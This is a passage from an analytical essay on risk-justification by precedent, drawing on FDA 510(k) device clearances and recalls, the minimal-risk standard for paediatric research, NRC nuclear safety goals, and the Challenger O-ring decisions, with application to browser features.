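The best-known example is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces it back through 95 devices across five decades. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg's summary, the ASR XL combined three characteristics that DePuy justified by pointing to different predicates, the older devices to which a new one is compared. Each of those older devices had some claim to be safe. Nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination, and DePuy had to recall the hip because it shed metal particles.

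This failure is different from the one in the ten small steps. Three features that each have a good record can still do harm together, just as two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. Comparing each feature with whichever predicate suits it best leaves out the combination, which is the only new part.

RAPS, the professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as concluding that the procedure cleared "a new device that was never shown to be safe and effective". They thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. In Australia's national register of joint replacements, surgeons were already redoing more ASR operations than conventional ones after nine months, and the gap widened later. A small or short trial could still have missed the problem.

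Ardaugh and colleagues chose this hip implant because it had failed, so their tracing of its ancestry shows how one bad device reached the market but not how often that happens. Many satisfactory devices may have equally long ancestries.

### Devices descended from recalled devices

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for faults with a high probability of injuring or killing someone. The study traced each device back to its predicates and forward to its descendants.

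Kadakia and colleagues could identify predicates for 127 of the 156 devices, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of the 104 (48.1%) had a descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later as matched devices without one (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

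The 44.1% is the share of seriously recalled devices that had a recalled predicate. The chance that a device with a recalled predicate will itself be seriously recalled is probably much lower, because Class I recalls are rare. About 0.9% of 510(k) devices have one within nine years. If that figure held for the matched devices, a rate 6.4 times as high would still be under 6%.

The ratio also doesn't prove that the new devices inherited a fault. Some kinds of device fail more often or more dangerously than others, and a new pump will normally cite an old pump, so both may be recalled because of problems common to pumps. In Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, 6.2% of plastic surgery devices had a recall, compared with 11.4% of all other 510(k) devices. Matching removes only the differences that researchers match for. A regulator may also watch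 devices that cite a recalled predicate more closely and so find more faults in them. Still, a sixfold difference is hard to explain entirely in these ways, and a recalled predicate is at least a warning sign, which the present rules allow everyone to disregard.

A larger study published alongside it, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), found weaker associations. It covers 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall by the end of 2020. Only 6.1% of the devices cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. For the 0.8% that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, the probability of a recall was about 9 percentage points higher than for devices whose predicates had none. The two studies counted different kinds of recall, so their results don't contradict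 each other.

### The defence of the route

According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, 80 of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved 510(k) devices. Critics sometimes cite the 510(k) share of serious recalls, but it doesn't account for how many more devices go through that route. Between 2003 and 2007, the FDA cleared nearly 12,000 low- and medium-risk devices through 510(k) and approved about 170 original applications through premarket approval, the stricter route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate.

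The rates favour the defence. These are the figures in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* for devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017:

| Probability within nine years | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any recall | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Class I recall | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The figures show that the great majority of 510(k) devices never have a serious recall. Premarket approval is for the devices that can do the most harm, so they are likely to have more recalls, however good the review. A higher recall rate among them therefore does not show that comparing a new device with an old one protects patients better than evidence about the new one.

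Stricter review also has limits. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices that had gone through premarket approval. Most features of the devices, their trials and their regulatory history had no significant association with later recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The researchers concluded that regulators need to keep watching devices after approval, a need that applies to both routes.

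The strongest practical reason for 510(k) is that most new devices really are slight variations on old ones. A clinical trial for every change in the handle of a pair of forceps would cost a great deal and delay improvements, much as Huber feared that screening kept out harmless pesticides. This is persuasive for forceps. It is less so for a permanent implant, because its faults may take years to appear and a surgeon has to operate again to remove it. (Nearly all AI-enabled devices also come through 510(k), which doesn't require a prospective test on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.)

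### The state of reform

In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices that relied on old predicates, starting with those more than ten years old, but dropped the idea after public comment. It decided that an old implant may have decades of evidence behind it, whereas for software a newer predicate is more likely to have modern security. In the larger of the two 2023 studies, devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, which gives the FDA's reasoning some support.

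In its draft guide of September 2023, the FDA asks manufacturers to judge a predicate by its record instead of its age. It recommends choosing one that was cleared on the basis of well-established methods, has performed at least as well as expected, has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use, and has never been recalled for a design fault. This would address the worst problems that Kadakia and colleagues found, but manufacturers don't have to follow the advice if they meet the legal test. The advice also doesn't prevent long chains of small changes, since a predicate with a clean record can still be the ninth of ten steps.

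The guide was still a draft two years later. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the "Under Construction" list, which is for documents the FDA intends to develop as resources permit but has not put on either of its two lists for publication that year. Guides on evidence for implants and on when manufacturers should supply clinical data were on the same list. The clinical data guide had also been there the year before, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CDRH Looks Ahead With FY 2025 Proposed Guidance Agenda*.

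The FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI and surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA and the industry have also agreed on terms for the next round of fees that manufacturers pay towards reviews. FDA officials said the terms would focus on more consistent reviews and on domestic priorities, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. A bigger change, such as barring every predicate with a serious recall, would probably require Congress to act, because the statute defines which devices are ineligible as predicates.

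### Research and the risks of daily life

Federal rules on medical research measure risk against a baseline that does not change when a study is approved. They define "minimal risk" as harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine medical and psychological examinations. The definition matters most for children, who cannot give informed consent. A review board may let researchers enrol healthy children in a study that won't benefit them if the risk is minimal and their parents give permission.

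For years boards applied this definition mostly by intuition, and a survey of their chairs found wide disagreement about ordinary procedures such as allergy skin tests. David Wendler and colleagues therefore estimated the risks of daily life in "Quantifying the Federal Minimal Risk Standard", a 2005 article in *JAMA*. They estimated that a car trip, the ordinary activity most likely to kill a healthy child, carries a risk of death of about 0.06 in a million for children up to 14 and 0.4 in a million for those aged 15 to 19. Sport was the main source of injuries. Basketball causes about 1,900 injuries, including 180 broken bones, for every million times a child plays. They concluded that boards were probably too cautious in many cases and were rejecting acceptable research.

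The numbers make the rule more consistent, but boards still need judgment to apply it. A study with a 0.2 in a million risk of death would be safer than a car trip for a 16-year-old but more than three times as dangerous as one for a ten-year-old. A child who takes 1,000 car trips a year has a yearly risk of about 60 in a million, so the result depends heavily on whether a board compares a procedure with one trip or a year of them.

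The longest dispute is about whose daily life boards should use for comparison. Under the relative reading, they should use the lives of the children who will take part. A child who lives on a dangerous street already faces more risk, so researchers could expose her to more. Under the uniform reading, boards should use the lives of average, healthy children in safe surroundings. The national commission that first proposed the definition, in the 1970s, referred to healthy children, but the final regulations omitted that reference.

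The relative reading has the same defect as the accepted-risk argument: it treats a danger that someone has had to put up with as permission for another. A Baltimore study from the 1990s shows why people object to this. Researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute tested cheaper methods of dealing with lead paint by following young children living in houses that had received only partial treatment. The researchers' defenders said that the families would otherwise have lived in similar houses or worse ones, and they may well have been right. In 2001 Maryland's highest court allowed two families to sue and harshly condemned the study. The defence is a claim about marginal risk, and it deserves a more careful answer than the court gave it. But the children's alternative was that bad only because nobody had made their landlords remove the paint.

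Even on the uniform reading, a critic can object that children ride in cars to get somewhere, while a study may not benefit them. To address this, Wendler proposed in another article the same year that research be compared with charitable activities, in which a child also takes a small risk for other people's benefit.

Under the research rule, researchers can't choose an unusually dangerous predecessor as the comparison, and approving one study doesn't raise the level of everyday risk used to judge the next. Even when a study poses only minimal risk, the board must also find that the researchers have reduced the risks where they can, and that the remaining risks are reasonable for the knowledge they expect to gain.

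### A thousandth of the existing risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for power plants in August 1986, two of them numerical. For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

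At the time, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000. The goals therefore come to 5 in 10 million a year for prompt deaths and 2 in a million for cancer.

This rule resembles the sheer size fallacy but differs in two ways. It compares the new risk with the total of existing risks, so a plant's owner can't choose whichever existing danger makes the plant look safest. The fraction it allows is also so small that a person's overall risk hardly changes. If ten facilities near the same town each used their whole allowance, the residents' risk of accidental death would rise by 1%. Even if each new facility's risk became part of the baseline for the next, the increase after ten would still be about 1%, because 1.001^10 ≈ 1.01. A rule that let each facility be as dangerous as something already accepted would not limit the increase this way.

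The limit keeps the total added risk small only if it applies to few hazards. A thousand hazards, each adding 0.1%, would double the risk, and the commission has no authority over others such as chemical plants or motorways. A small fraction of a large total can also be bigger than it sounds. The goal for prompt deaths is somewhat higher than an American's yearly chance of dying by lightning, so using Hansson's lightning comparison would set a stricter limit than the commission's.

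The goals also count only deaths, whereas much of the harm from the 2011 Fukushima accident came from driving more than 100,000 people from their homes. Meeting the goals doesn't by itself justify a plant, since a useless plant would not be worth even a tiny risk. The commission's accompanying statement partly addresses this by saying that the risk to society should also be comparable to or lower than that of practical alternatives for generating electricity. Nobody can directly observe a risk of 5 in 10 million a year, so engineers have to calculate it from models of how equipment and people fail. Such figures can be far from the truth, as the shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was.

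### How damage became the standard at NASA

A fixed standard helps only if people keep to it. The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets relied on rubber O-rings to hold back burning gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but gas eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. The shuttle returned safely, engineers studied the damage, and flights continued, with more erosion on later ones.

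Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report describes how officials reasoned about O-ring erosion. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman disagreed, comparing the ring to a bridge that is supposed to carry a load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody understood it.

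The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people believed that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. At each review, they had documented the damage to the shuttle's booster seals, explained it and formally classed it as an acceptable risk. The next review then started from the assumption that this damage was normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. If she is right, telling people to follow procedure would not have helped much, because they came to accept the damage by following it.

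On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest launch temperature so far. Managers found their evidence inconclusive, and the company withdrew its advice. The engineers had been expected to show that this flight would be riskier than previous ones, which had become the standard.

In the shuttle case, as in the chain of medical devices, each approval became evidence for the next. But NASA was judging the same joint repeatedly, whereas the defender of a label-printing website compares it with something different, which may have been equally risky all along. So with the O-rings, somebody needed to go back to the original requirement and ask why the joint no longer met it. A new browser feature has no such requirement, so its critics have to ask about its benefits, the alternatives and who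 is exposed.

### Why organisations keep making the argument

Whoever proposes a new capability usually chooses what to compare it with, and the accepted-risk argument requires only one accepted capability that is riskier. If users have accepted ten capabilities with risks from 1 to 10, a new one with a risk of 9 passes, although it is more dangerous than eight of them. A reviewer who required new capabilities to be no riskier than the average would reject it.

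Reviewers also tend to judge each case in isolation, as if the information at hand were all there is. *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, by Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues, applies the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on this tendency to car safety standards. It recommends judging a wide set of options together. The paper's main example, the standard ISO 26262, defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable by society's moral ideas. The standard gives little help with making that judgment well, so a busy team has good reason to rely on a precedent.

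Precedents are useful too, because they save time and stop an official from approving one company's product and refusing its rival's on a whim. A team that had to justify every feature from first principles would ship very little. Precedents become a problem when they replace judgment instead of informing it, and commercial pressure encourages this. Johnsen and colleagues observe that companies that build safety-critical systems exist mainly to make a profit.

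Often no one is responsible for tracking the total risk. An FDA reviewer is responsible for one submission and a manufacturer for its own devices, but no one is responsible for how much the fiftieth device in a chain differs from the first. Similarly, a browser feature has a team and a reviewer, but there may be no one assigned to the combined risk of fifty features, which grows even when each feature's risk is small. The nuclear goals address this better because they apply to a whole plant, so its owner can't divide the risk among a thousand valves and defend each one separately. Johnsen and colleagues would require engineers to state whatever risk remains, justify it, and plan to keep reducing it, which would at least leave a record that someone could use to add up the risks.

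No published study appears to have counted how often computer security engineers justify a feature by pointing to a riskier one, or how those features turned out. Johnsen and colleagues' paper is a conceptual analysis and contains no such data. The disputes over WebRTC and WebUSB are well documented because those features were contentious, so they are a poor sample of ordinary decisions. Browser makers discuss many proposals on public mailing lists, so a researcher could sample them at random and count the comparisons. It would be harder to find out whether a comparison changed anyone's mind, since a team may settle on a feature for other reasons and add the comparison afterwards.
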